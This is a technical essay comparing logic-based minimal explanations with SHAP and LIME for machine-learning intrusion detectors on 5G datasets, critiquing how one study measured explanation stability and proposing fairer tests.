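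Ten such alerts would give c a rate of 100% and b a rate of 0%, although the two have identical roles in the model. Reversing the order would swap the rates. The explanations would agree perfectly either way, but c would be favored over b only because of the order of the columns in the dataset. The published algorithm for VoTE-XAI uses a fixed order.

A random order for each alert would give b and c about 50% each, but it would not make all minimal explanations equally likely in general. For the rule "a or (b and c)", with all three true, a random order returns {a} two thirds of the time and {b, c} one third of the time.

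Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't always leave a single answer either, because Törnblom and colleagues found as many as 609 equally short ones for a single prediction. They also trained a larger malware classifier and explained its prediction for an app that requested every permission. The deletion filter returned five permissions: loading browser plugins, writing browser history and bookmarks, installing shortcuts, reading device settings, and uninstalling shortcuts. The shortest explanation had two, sending text messages and keeping Wi-Fi awake. These explanations have a Dice score of 0, yet both are correct for the same app and model. Different minimal explanations for two alerts therefore don't show that the model treats the alerts differently.

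### Counting them all

The obvious remedy is to count every minimal explanation. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution of feature $j$ as the share of an alert's minimal explanations that contain it. If $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all minimal explanations for alert $x$, then

$$\mathrm{FFA}_j(x) = \frac{|\{E \in \mathcal{A}(x) : j \in E\}|}{|\mathcal{A}(x)|}.$$

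In the example "(a and b) or (a and c)", a scores 1, while b and c score 0.5 each. The order of the features no longer affects the scores.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) calls this measure "unbiased". That is fair with respect to tie-breaking, but the count still gives higher scores to features that have many interchangeable partners. Suppose a detector raises an alert if x is true, or if y is true together with any one of nine other features, $z_1$ to $z_9$. When everything is true, the ten minimal explanations are {x} and nine pairs that contain y. So y scores 0.9 and x only 0.1, even though x guarantees the alert by itself and y does not.

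Voting theory has the same problem. If features are voters and an alert is a motion that passes, a minimal explanation is a coalition that wins but would lose if any one member left. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses this parallel to turn minimal explanations into scores. The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that a voter belongs to, and formal feature attribution is this count divided by the total number of minimal winning coalitions. The Deegan-Packel index splits the credit for each of these coalitions equally among its members. Yu and colleagues use the same idea in a weighted version of their measure. Biradar and colleagues add a responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal explanation that contains the feature.

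| Score in the ten-explanation example | x | y | Each z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Weighted version | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Responsibility index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one with a certain list of properties. This helps a researcher who already knows which properties matter, but it doesn't make one index right for explaining alerts. All three indices give 0 to a feature that appears in no minimal explanation.

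### Why 100% is special

A feature is in all of an alert's minimal explanations exactly when changing that feature alone can flip the prediction.

Suppose that changing feature $j$ alone to some other value would flip the prediction. A set without $j$ allows that change, so it cannot guarantee the prediction. Every sufficient set, and therefore every minimal explanation, must contain $j$.

Now suppose that no change to $j$ alone can flip the prediction. Then the other features together are sufficient. Running the deletion filter on them produces a minimal explanation without $j$, so $j$ is not in every minimal explanation.

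This is a special case of a duality that Yu and colleagues use in their algorithm. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction. Every minimal explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so if changing $j$ alone can flip the prediction, every minimal explanation must include $j$.

Changing one feature alone can therefore alter the prediction for an alert if that feature is in every minimal explanation, but not if it is in only 99% of them. The proof does not show how large the change must be, or whether the new value ever occurs in real traffic.

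Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that the high stability they found also provides some confidence in single explanations. This holds for features that appear in 100% of the minimal explanations, because the filter will include them in whichever explanation it returns. A feature that appears in 70% may be in all of the single explanations or in none of them, depending on the order in which the filter tests features.

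### Pooling and averaging

There are two ways to get from individual alerts to a rate for an attack class. If alert $i$ has $N_i$ minimal explanations and $m_i$ of them contain the feature, then for $n$ alerts

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad r_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{N_i}.$$

Suppose one alert has two explanations, both containing feature $j$, and another has 200, of which 20 contain $j$. The pooled rate is 22 out of 202, or 11%. The averaged rate is the mean of 100% and 10%, or 55%. Pooling gives the second alert a hundred times as much weight as the first because it has more explanations.

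Imbalances can be far larger than this. Törnblom and colleagues found between 191 and 576,834 minimal explanations per prediction for a model that classified sonar signals. In a pooled rate, one of these predictions could count about 3,000 times as much as another. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe their rates as frequencies "across all minimal explanations within each attack class", which suggests that they pooled the explanations. If so, a few alerts with many explanations may largely determine some of their results.

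Averaging the per-alert rates is usually the better choice for within-class consistency, because the question is about alerts. But an averaged rate of 50% could mean that the feature is in half of each alert's explanations, or that it is in all the explanations for half the alerts and none for the rest. Also reporting the share of alerts in which the feature is in every explanation would help distinguish these cases. The averaged and pooled rates agree at 0% and 100%, since either can reach those values only if every alert's rate does.

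Counting more explanations per alert also does not enlarge the sample. If eleven alerts have 500 explanations each, any confidence interval should still use a sample size of eleven.

### Why SHAP can give the same feature almost nothing

Suppose a detector uses only feature $j$ and outputs 0 (benign) if a flow has one particular value of $j$ and 1 (malicious) otherwise. SHAP uses background data to represent features that are not yet known. If one of 1,000 background rows has the benign value, the average output is 0.999. Revealing the alert's value of $j$ raises this to 1, so $j$ has a SHAP score of 0.001. Yet {j} is the only minimal explanation, so $j$ has a rate of 100%. If none of the background rows had the benign value, the SHAP score would be 0.

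The two methods can rank features in opposite orders. The table below again uses the rule "(a and b) or (a and c)", with all three features true in the alert. In the background data, the features are independent, and b and c are each true half the time.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of minimal explanations | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score if a is true in half the background rows | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
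| SHAP score if a is true in 999 of 1,000 background rows | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model and the alert are the same in the last two rows. SHAP captures what changes the output on average. It divides up the difference between the output for this alert and the average output, and a value that nearly every row of the data shares cannot account for much of that difference. Minimal explanations capture what could change the prediction in the worst case, so a single value that flips the prediction is enough, however rare it is.

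Which method is more useful depends on the purpose. The rare value matters to someone worried about evasion, because an attacker may be able to choose it. SHAP may be more useful to an analyst who wants to know how a flow differs from ordinary traffic. A high rate alongside a SHAP score near zero, which is common in the 5G study, therefore does not by itself show that either method has failed.

### The dispute over Shapley values

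Some researchers regard such results as failures of SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal explanation. They prove that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no functions give an irrelevant feature the largest absolute Shapley value. Better approximation would not help, since these results concern the exact values.

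SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that appears in no minimal explanation. Suppose a detector uses the rule "a or (b and c)", and an alert has a and b but not c. The only minimal explanation is {a}, so b is irrelevant. If each feature is independently true in half the background data, b still gets a SHAP score of 0.04. This is because SHAP's average includes the case where only b is known, and knowing that b is true makes an alert more likely. Once c is known to be absent, b makes no difference.

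The permission tree from Törnblom and colleagues shows the opposite error. The permission to send text messages is in one of the app's two minimal explanations, but it scores exactly 0 if SHAP explains the yes-or-no verdict and each permission is independently present in half the background apps. It raises the probability of "malware" from 0.75 to 1 when only the permission to install packages is known, and lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5 when only the permission to uninstall shortcuts is known, so the two effects cancel out. The zero depends partly on which output SHAP explains, because the same permission scores 0.15, the second highest of the three, when SHAP explains the tree's numerical output.

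One reply, *The Explanation Game* (2025), comes from the critics' own group and attributes the problem to SHAP's use of average outputs as the value of each set of features, rather than to Shapley values themselves. One alternative is to give a set the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is always 0. In the example "(a and b) or (a and c)", a would get 2/3 and b and c would get 1/6 each, whatever the background data.

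*Shapley Revisited* (2025) also suggests that other measures derived from the Shapley value could fix SHAP's theoretical drawbacks. But it notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no measure that correctly identifies the relevant features can be efficient in general. SHAP is fast on tree models partly because it solves an easier problem than deciding relevance.

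The criticism proves that SHAP scores can mislead about which features are relevant, but not how often they do so on trained detectors. Yu and colleagues give one example from a small model trained to predict income, where both SHAP and LIME gave weight to a person's relationship status, although it was in neither of the two minimal explanations. This is an error if a positive score is supposed to mean "the prediction depended on this", which is probably how many analysts read it.

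### Impossible inputs and linked features

The guarantee of a minimal explanation covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, and Yu and colleagues note that this makes the explanations longer than necessary. In 5G-NIDD, for example, sTtl determines sHops, but the checker can change sTtl without changing sHops, producing a flow that cannot exist. If such impossible flows are the only ones that would flip the prediction, sTtl still gets a rate of 100%.

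Restricting the analysis to possible inputs doesn't solve the problem cleanly, because it can change the rates even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model uses sTtl and ignores sHops. Without this restriction, sHops is in no minimal explanation. With it, fixing sHops also fixes sTtl, so for every minimal explanation that contains sTtl, there is another with sHops in its place. If sTtl had a rate of 100% before, both features now have a rate of 50%.

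*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an extreme example. A classifier uses only the last of $n$ features, but that feature is true exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are true. With 21 features, all of them true, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the prediction. There are therefore 184,756 minimal explanations that omit the feature the model uses, and only one that includes it. Each ignored feature has a rate of 50%, while the rate of the feature the model uses is close to zero.

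Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. In this example, only the explanation with the last feature remains. But the method requires someone to know the constraints, and it makes finding explanations much harder computationally.

The guarantee also applies only to the predicted class, not to the model's confidence, as Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point out in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*. In the income model from Yu and colleagues, the person's total score was −0.407, where anything below zero means a low income. One minimal explanation guarantees only that the score is at most −0.001, so the model's confidence could fall from 60% to barely more than 50%. Chagas and colleagues propose explanations that also guarantee a minimum confidence, though these need a few more features.

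### When the list is incomplete

Finding every minimal explanation may take too long. Törnblom and colleagues managed it for about 89% of the predictions they tried, using models with 50 shallow trees and at most 60 features. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani needed about 17 hours per attack class on average for MSA, which has 478 features. They therefore set a one-hour time limit for the stability analysis, so their rates for MSA come from incomplete lists of explanations.

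The search algorithm determines which explanations are found first, so an incomplete list is not a random sample. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) proves that calculating the exact shares is intractable in general, even given all the contrastive explanations. Its method approximates the shares by first searching for contrastive explanations and collecting minimal explanations along the way, which tends to produce a varied list early on. Once this slows down, the method searches for minimal explanations directly.

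A researcher can confirm a rate of 100% without listing every minimal explanation. By the proof above, it is enough to free the feature, keep all the others fixed and check whether the prediction can change. Finding one minimal explanation on MSA can involve hundreds of such checks, and VoTE-XAI does it in about 0.002 seconds, so they could quickly test any feature that appears in every explanation on an incomplete list.

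## SHAP and minimal explanations compared on 5G attacks

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani ran SHAP and VoTE-XAI on the same alerts from the same detectors. They concluded that VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations are shorter and more stable than SHAP's. Their figures support the claim about length well, but the claim about stability is harder to assess because they measured stability differently for each method.

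### Three detectors and 268 alerts

The two researchers trained an XGBoost classifier on each dataset. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. Each classifier had 100 trees, up to ten levels deep.

| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 92 | 478 | 83 |
| Attack classes | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Attacks detected in the test set | 147,306 of 147,341 | 4,842 of 4,846 | 1,646 of 1,646 |
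| Harmless records flagged | 37 of 95,833 | 34 of 186 | 2 of 411 |
| Alerts explained | 88 | 80 | 100 |

The MSA detector is weaker than its accuracy of 99.2% suggests. Nearly all the test records are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have reached 96.3%. The MSA detector also flagged 18% of the harmless records. Its explanations therefore describe a model that is much better at recognising attacks than harmless signalling.

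### What the explanations contained

| | Features with a positive SHAP score | Features in one minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 16–20 | 4–6 |

SHAP's lists are long partly because the study counted every feature with a positive score, however small. An analyst could cut the lists to any length, but a shortened list, unlike a minimal explanation, would not guarantee the verdict.

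The two methods largely agree on the shared features. In 5G-NIDD, both identify Seq, Offset and sTtl. Seq has a mean SHAP score between 3.1 and 4.3 in every attack class, and it appears in 100% of the minimal explanations in seven of the eight classes and 85% in UDP scans. sTtl also appears in 100% in seven classes, but in 68% in SYN floods, and Offset appears in close to 100% in every class. In PFCP, both methods rank Fwd IAT Min first, which is the shortest gap between packets sent in the forward direction. In almost every class, its mean SHAP score is between 0.71 and 0.98 and it appears in 93–100% of the minimal explanations.

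A rate of 100% means that changing the feature alone can reverse the classification, so each of the 77 alerts in those seven classes would be labelled benign for some value of Seq, though that value may not be realistic.

The methods agree less about class-specific features. In the minimal explanations, ECO, which marks ping requests, has a rate of 92.3% in slow-rate denial-of-service attacks and 96.4% in HTTP floods, but only 4.6–10.4% in scans and ICMP floods. In MSA, a field for the type of security header is frequent only in attacks that desynchronise a message counter. The size of an identity field is frequent in two attacks that push a phone onto a less secure connection. SHAP's class-specific features include mean packet size (sMeanPktSz) for SYN floods and total bytes (TotBytes) for ICMP floods.

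For the PFCP dataset, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found no class-specific features in the minimal explanations. SHAP, however, produced candidates, including the standard deviation of packet length for session establishment floods. The two methods therefore differ even on whether this dataset has any class-specific features.

### Where the two methods diverge

Many features that are frequent in minimal explanations have SHAP scores near zero.

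| Feature | Attack class | Share of minimal explanations | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dTtl (time-to-live from the destination) | SYN scan | 97% | 0 |
| TotBytes | SYN scan | 91.6% | 0 |
| ECO | Slow-rate denial of service | 92.3% | 0.24 |
| Bwd Pkts/s (packets per second in reverse) | PFCP modification flood (DUPL) | 33.9% | 0.0023 |
| Flow IAT Max (longest gap between packets) | PFCP modification flood (DUPL) | 33.7% | 0.0009 |

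The two methods disagree most clearly on dTtl, which appears in 83–99% of the minimal explanations in several attack classes but has a mean SHAP score of 0 in most of them. For slow-rate attacks, the mean score is 0 in the study's text but 0.64 in its summary table. In MSA, three groups of signalling fields each appear in 100% of the minimal explanations for authentication relay attacks, but their mean SHAP scores are below 0.07.

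The two researchers take such gaps as a sign that SHAP may mislead analysts, because VoTE-XAI's explanations are provably correct about the model. But SHAP measures a feature's average effect and minimal explanations reflect the worst case, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Correlated features may also contribute. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues mention them as a possible cause of disagreements that earlier studies found between explanation methods for intrusion detectors.

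A mean SHAP score of exactly 0 doesn't necessarily show that dTtl had no effect. The study treats features with negative scores as irrelevant to the alert, and its reported ranges start at 0, so it may have counted negative scores as 0. If so, dTtl may have pushed many of these alerts towards "benign". The signed scores would show whether it did.

Conversely, all of SHAP's top-ranked features appeared in the minimal explanations. This counts in SHAP's favour, because Huang and Marques-Silva had proved that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and none of SHAP's top features here was irrelevant. The one-hour limit on MSA doesn't weaken this result, since a longer search could only have added features.

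The test was easy to pass, though, because each alert in 5G-NIDD and PFCP has hundreds of minimal explanations, and a feature counts as found if it appears in just one. For example, the destination address is one of SHAP's top features in PFCP, but it is missing from the study's list of the most important features in minimal explanations, even though that list includes features with rates as low as 33%.

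The comparison was much stricter on SHAP. It counted a feature as overlooked if its SHAP score was close to zero, but counted any feature with a score above zero when measuring explanation length. Flow IAT Max, with a score of 0.0009, therefore added to the length of SHAP's explanation and was also counted as missing from it.

### Are minimal explanations more stable?

For SHAP, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani recorded each feature's lowest, mean and highest score within an attack class, and treated a wide range as a sign of instability. Scores ranged from 0 to 8.28 in 5G-NIDD, from 0 to 2.91 in MSA and from 0 to 1.17 in PFCP. For VoTE-XAI, they calculated how often each feature appeared across all the minimal explanations in the class, and treated high rates as a sign of stability.

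The same explanations can look unstable when measured by how much a feature's score varies, yet perfectly stable when measured by how often the feature is present. In SYN floods, the SHAP score of sMeanPktSz ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, with a mean of 3.80. The score varies widely, but it is always positive, so the feature's occurrence rate among the positive SHAP scores is 100%.

The reverse is also possible. If each alert has equal weight, the 68% rate for sTtl in SYN floods could come from seven alerts with sTtl in all their minimal explanations and four with it in 12% of theirs. Reporting only the lowest and highest values would then give 12% and 100%, and sTtl would look unstable too.

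The spread of SHAP scores can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Scores as high as 8.28 can't be changes in probability, so they are almost certainly changes in XGBoost's raw output, which is in log-odds. A rise in log-odds from 5 to 9 increases the probability of an attack only from 99.3% to 99.99%, so a feature's score can vary a lot between alerts that the model gives almost the same probability.

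The ranges also depend on the number of alerts. For normally distributed scores, the gap between the lowest and highest scores is on average 2.8 standard deviations with 8 alerts, 3.2 with 11 and 3.9 with 25. PFCP's scores would therefore have wider ranges than MSA's even if their standard deviations were the same.

The study found that SHAP scores generally fluctuate, but some did not vary at all. TotBytes scored 5.99 in all 11 ICMP floods, and the standard deviation of packet length scored 0.586 in all 25 PFCP session establishment floods. These constant scores may mean that the alerts were nearly identical, but the flows could still differ, because decision trees treat all values between two thresholds alike. If the model processes 25 alerts identically, they are hardly better evidence of stability than one alert.

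#### One explanation or hundreds

The study used one minimal explanation per alert to measure the length of VoTE-XAI's explanations, but used all the minimal explanations for each alert to measure their stability. An analyst who wants a short explanation will see only one, and the study did not measure how stable single explanations are.

The published rates give a lower limit on similarity for some classes. In UDP floods, Seq, sTtl and sMeanPktSz all have rates of 100%, so any two minimal explanations share at least those three features. If both contain 6 features, their Dice score is at least 0.5. If both contain 15, it is at least 0.2. The actual score could be anywhere from the lower limit to 1.

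The study's wording suggests that it pooled the explanations from different alerts. If so, alerts with many explanations may also count far more than alerts with few. Finding all the explanations for an alert took between 0.5 and 9 seconds on 5G-NIDD, so the number of explanations per alert probably varies a good deal.

Pooling can't distort a rate of 100%, but such a rate is based on only 11 alerts per class in 5G-NIDD and eight in MSA, or fewer if the sampling drew the same alert twice.

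#### PFCP and MSA

The study describes PFCP's minimal explanations as highly stable, but apart from Fwd IAT Min, the features it lists have rates of only 33–38%. Suppose every explanation has five features, Fwd IAT Min is in all of them, and no other feature exceeds 38%. The remaining rates must add up to 4, so the mean Dice score between two explanations from the pool is at most

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1^2 + 0.38 \times 4\right) \approx 0.50.$$

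On average, then, two explanations would share at most half their features. The study found that the set of frequent features was nearly identical across the four attack classes, which is between-class similarity. If features appear at almost the same rates in every class, two explanations from different classes are about as similar as two from the same class, and the within-minus-between score of Fan and colleagues would be close to zero.

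Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani expected this result because the PFCP floods produce similar traffic. That is reasonable, but the similarity also means the dataset can't show whether either method explains different kinds of attack differently.

The MSA rates have two other problems. The first is that the researchers limited the search to one hour, when a full search takes about 17 hours per attack class, or roughly two hours per alert. They ran about half of the search on average if the limit applied to each alert, or about 6% if it applied to a whole class. An incomplete list will look more uniform than the full one if the search finds similar explanations one after another.

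The study also summarises many MSA results by groups of features, such as a group of five fields that deal with mobility. If a group counts as present whenever any of its members is, two explanations with no field in common can both count towards the same rate of 100%. Grouping is sensible when fields duplicate one another, and judging by their names, three of the MSA features hold the same network code in different formats. But grouping makes MSA's rates hard to compare with those for single features in 5G-NIDD.

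### A like-for-like test

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani say they chose each measure to reflect the "native output" of its method, "rather than forcing identical representations". This helps because turning SHAP scores into a set would discard their sizes, and a minimal explanation has no scores to compare. Separate measures are fine for describing each method, but they can't show which is more stable.

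A fairer comparison would give each method one set of features per alert, with the same number of features in both:

1. Merge features that are exact copies, and sample alerts from separate attacks where possible.
2. Compute one minimal explanation for each alert and count its features, $k$.
3. Take the $k$ features with the highest SHAP scores for the same alert.
4. For each method, measure similarity within and between attack classes, with a correction for chance.
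5. Resample whole attacks to estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the methods.

The order of the features affects which minimal explanation VoTE-XAI returns, so step 2 should use a fixed order in one run and a random order for each alert in another. If VoTE-XAI did better than SHAP in both runs, that would be good evidence that its single explanations are more stable.

A second comparison could use scores for both methods. Each feature's share of an alert's minimal explanations is a score between 0 and 1. Dividing SHAP's positive scores by the highest one for that alert can put them on a similar scale. A researcher could then calculate, for each method, how well the feature rankings of different alerts match.

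Neither comparison needs much computing power on the two smaller feature sets. At 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert, finding all the minimal explanations for 1,000 alerts from each of the eight 5G-NIDD classes would take 1 to 20 hours. All 1,646 PFCP alerts would take less than an hour. Nobody has to check the explanations by hand to calculate similarity, so the samples don't have to be small.

### What class-specific means when the detector ignores classes

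The detectors learned only to separate attacks from harmless traffic. A high rate in one class therefore means that the feature helps to distinguish those attacks from harmless traffic, but not necessarily from other attacks.

A feature can even appear class-specific when it has the same value in every attack. Suppose a detector flags a flow if "(p and e) or q" is true. In HTTP floods, p and e are true and q is false, so the only minimal explanation is {p, e}. In port scans, e and q are true and p is false, so the only minimal explanation is {q}. Feature e appears in 100% of the explanations for HTTP floods and 0% of those for port scans, although it is true in both attacks and so can't help an analyst tell them apart.

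The same could be true of ECO. Its rates show that the model needs ECO much more often for its verdict on HTTP floods and slow-rate attacks than for its verdict on scans. Finding out whether ECO also separates these attacks from scans would require comparing its values in the flows.

Conversely, a feature that perfectly separates one attack from another may hardly appear in the explanations. Whether a flow uses UDP distinguishes a UDP flood from a SYN flood, which uses TCP. But harmless traffic uses both protocols, so a detector that only separates attacks from harmless traffic may gain little from this feature. SHAP did give udp less importance than Seq and Offset in UDP floods, but this is little evidence of how useful udp would be for naming the attack.

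This also limits what the PFCP result can show. The four floods may look alike in the data, or the detector may not have needed to learn their differences. A classifier trained to tell the four floods apart would help decide which is true. If it classified new attacks accurately, the data would have to contain features that distinguish the floods, and minimal explanations of its predictions would show which ones it used.

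Training with two labels favours shared features, because a feature that helps to catch all eight attacks is more useful than one that catches only SYN floods. The high rates of Seq, sTtl and Offset are therefore expected. But the model wasn't trained to tell the attacks apart, so such training can't explain any differences between the classes.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani examined the explanations of all 37 false alarms, the harmless flows that the 5G-NIDD detector had flagged. The minimal explanations often included Seq but not dTtl, SynAck or dHops, the number of hops from the destination. Seq is therefore a poor sign that an alert is genuine, even though it is in nearly every explanation of a real attack. They suggest that an expert could give lower priority to alerts whose explanations lack the other features. The idea is promising, but they compared the false alarms mainly with UDP floods,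 and 37 false alarms from one dataset are not enough to establish a rule.

An earlier version of the study also describes a small trial of whether explanations help to identify the type of attack. The researchers gave ChatGPT the features and values that each method selected. With SHAP's features, it often mistook denial-of-service attacks for probing, but with VoTE-XAI's it recognised both scans and denial-of-service attacks in most cases. The minimal explanations may therefore carry information about the attack class. But the feature values may be characteristic of an attack regardless of how the detector used them, and the paper gives no success rates.

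### Follow-up work

The study appeared in the *Journal of Information Security and Applications* in 2026. Linköping University's page on Federica Uccello lists two more papers from that year, both for conferences. *Mission Explainable*, whose three other co-authors include the collectors of the MSA data, moves from feature attribution to choosing a response to an attack. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* is about trade-offs in AI-based 5G intrusion detection.

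Uccello also leads a project that continues the ChatGPT trial. It began in September 2025 and is due to end in October 2026, according to *AIR2 Experiments*, a project listing from NAISS, the Swedish body that allocates supercomputer time to researchers. The plan is to give language models logic-based explanations of 4G and 5G alerts and test whether the models can classify the attacks and recommend valid countermeasures. This could show whether the explanations are useful, but not whether they are more stable than SHAP's.

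No one appears to have published an independent replication of the stability comparison by early December 2026. *ExAI5G* (2026) also applies logic-based explanations to 5G intrusion detection, but with a different detector and explanation method, so its results can't confirm or refute the comparison. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani have put their code and data online, so other researchers could rerun their analysis with matched measures and larger samples.

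## How a consistent explanation can be wrong about the model

A method that returns the same five features for every alert gets a perfect score for within-class consistency without using the model. Its explanations also stay the same if the method is run again, the input changes slightly, or the model is retrained or even replaced with random guessing.

Subtracting the similarity between classes reduces this method's score to 0, but a lookup table could avoid that penalty. One of the datasets that Fan and colleagues used has 36 malware families and 295 features, enough to assign each family five of its own. The table would return the five features assigned to whichever family the classifier predicts. Explanations would then be identical within a predicted family and share no features across families, so the score would be 1. LIME, the best of the five real methods on that dataset, averaged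 0.611, and SHAP averaged 0.354.

The lookup table works only if the classifier predicts the family. If a detector outputs only "benign" or "malicious", a method can produce similarly consistent explanations from the input alone, for example by listing the five features whose values are furthest from the average for harmless traffic. SYN floods resemble one another, so they would get similar lists, and UDP floods would get different ones. These lists contain no information about which features the detector used, but an analyst would probably find them sensible because they describe what is unusual about the traffic.

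*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that anyone who introduces a metric for explanations should state its "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without improving the property of interest. For within-class consistency, the risk would be that a method can score well by describing the input and ignoring the model.

### Edge detectors and randomised models

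Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this point about image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map scores each pixel's relevance to the prediction. Some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map can easily accept it as the reason the network classified the image as a bird.

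The researchers devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps reflect what a network has learned, they should change a great deal in both tests.

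Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its combination with GradCAM both failed. In the first test, their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether pixels were ranked by signed or absolute score. The signed ranking lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute ranking stayed similar.

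Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input is visible in the explanation whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues found that this effect is especially strong for inputs that are mostly zeros, as the Android data are. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly 0 to every permission or call that an app lacks. If two apps contain the same 20 of the 295 features, two top-five lists picked at random from those 20 have an expected Dice score of 0.25, compared with 0.02 for random lists from all 295. Apps in one family can therefore get similar explanations partly because the apps themselves are similar.

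Fan and colleagues used the phrase "sanity checks" in their title but did not run these tests, which they considered too closely tied to image networks and gradients. But the label test needs no gradients, so it also works for random forests and XGBoost. For an intrusion detector, a researcher could shuffle the benign and malicious labels, retrain the model, explain the same flows and recalculate the within-class consistency. If the consistency for SYN floods was 0.80 with the original model and 0.70 with the retrained one, most of the agreement would depend little on what the original model had learned about attacks.

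*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to object detectors, and papers on new image models now use them as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that randomising a model's layers changed its saliency maps a lot, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model sees. However, passing the tests shows only that the output depends on the weights in some way. A method that used the weights only as a seed for picking five features at random would almost certainly pass both tests, yet it would return the same five features for every alert and reveal nothing about why the detector raised them.

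### Agreement that comes from the settings

SHAP and LIME query the model, but both need settings, and people normally use the same settings for every alert. This can bias all the explanations in the same way.

One such setting is SHAP's background data. Suppose a detector's output is $2u + v$, and every SYN flood has $u = 1$ and $v = 1$. For an additive model like this, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. If the background is harmless traffic in which $u$ averages 0 and $v$ averages 0.5, the scores are 2 and 0.5. If the background consists of other attacks, with averages of 1 and 0.2, the scores are 0 and 0.8. The top feature for every SYN flood is therefore $u$ in the first case and $v$ in the second. The explanations within each set are identical, and both sets are correct, but the first compares the floods with harmless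 traffic and the second compares them with other attacks. An analyst who doesn't know which background the method used may draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

A fixed random seed can make explanations consistent by giving them the same error. Suppose the correct LIME coefficients of features a and b are 0.10 and 0.09, and sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each. If a researcher explains many near-identical alerts with a separate seed for each, b ranks above a about 41% of the time, and two alerts have the same top feature only 52% of the time. If all the alerts share one seed, their errors are practically the same, so they have the same top feature, with a 41% chance that it is the wrong one. A fixed deletion order has a similar effect on minimal explanations.

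Some fixes for LIME's randomness reduce the error in its explanations, while others only make the same error repeat. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* describes several variants. S-LIME adds samples until the explanation stabilizes, which reduces the error. DLIME removes the randomness by building its samples from the cluster of training data nearest to the input. This makes its explanations more consistent, but the limited cluster can make them less accurate near the input.

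In their own experiments on the CIC-IDS-2018 intrusion dataset, the two researchers ran LIME 30 times on the same inputs and compared the top ten features. The overlap depended on the kind of random noise that LIME added to the input. It reached 0.99 for one classifier with Pareto noise but was only 0.71 for another with Gaussian noise. These figures are rough because they come from only three inputs. LIME's usual linear model could also fit very badly. For XGBoost with Gaussian noise, it explained less than 5% of the variation in the classifier's outputs. An explanation based on such a fit would reveal little about the classifier even if every run returned the same features.

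### An audit with rule-valid traffic

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such settings affect intrusion detection. When LIME alters a network flow, it can produce traffic that cannot exist, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags or a mean packet length above the maximum. The classifier's training data contained no such flows, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits its linear model to those outputs.

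The researchers built a version of LIME that avoids this. It draws a protocol from the training data, takes the other discrete values from training records with that protocol, and adds Gaussian noise to the continuous features. It then applies rules to repair each altered copy, such as setting TCP flags to zero when the protocol isn't TCP and restoring the order of minimum, mean and maximum.

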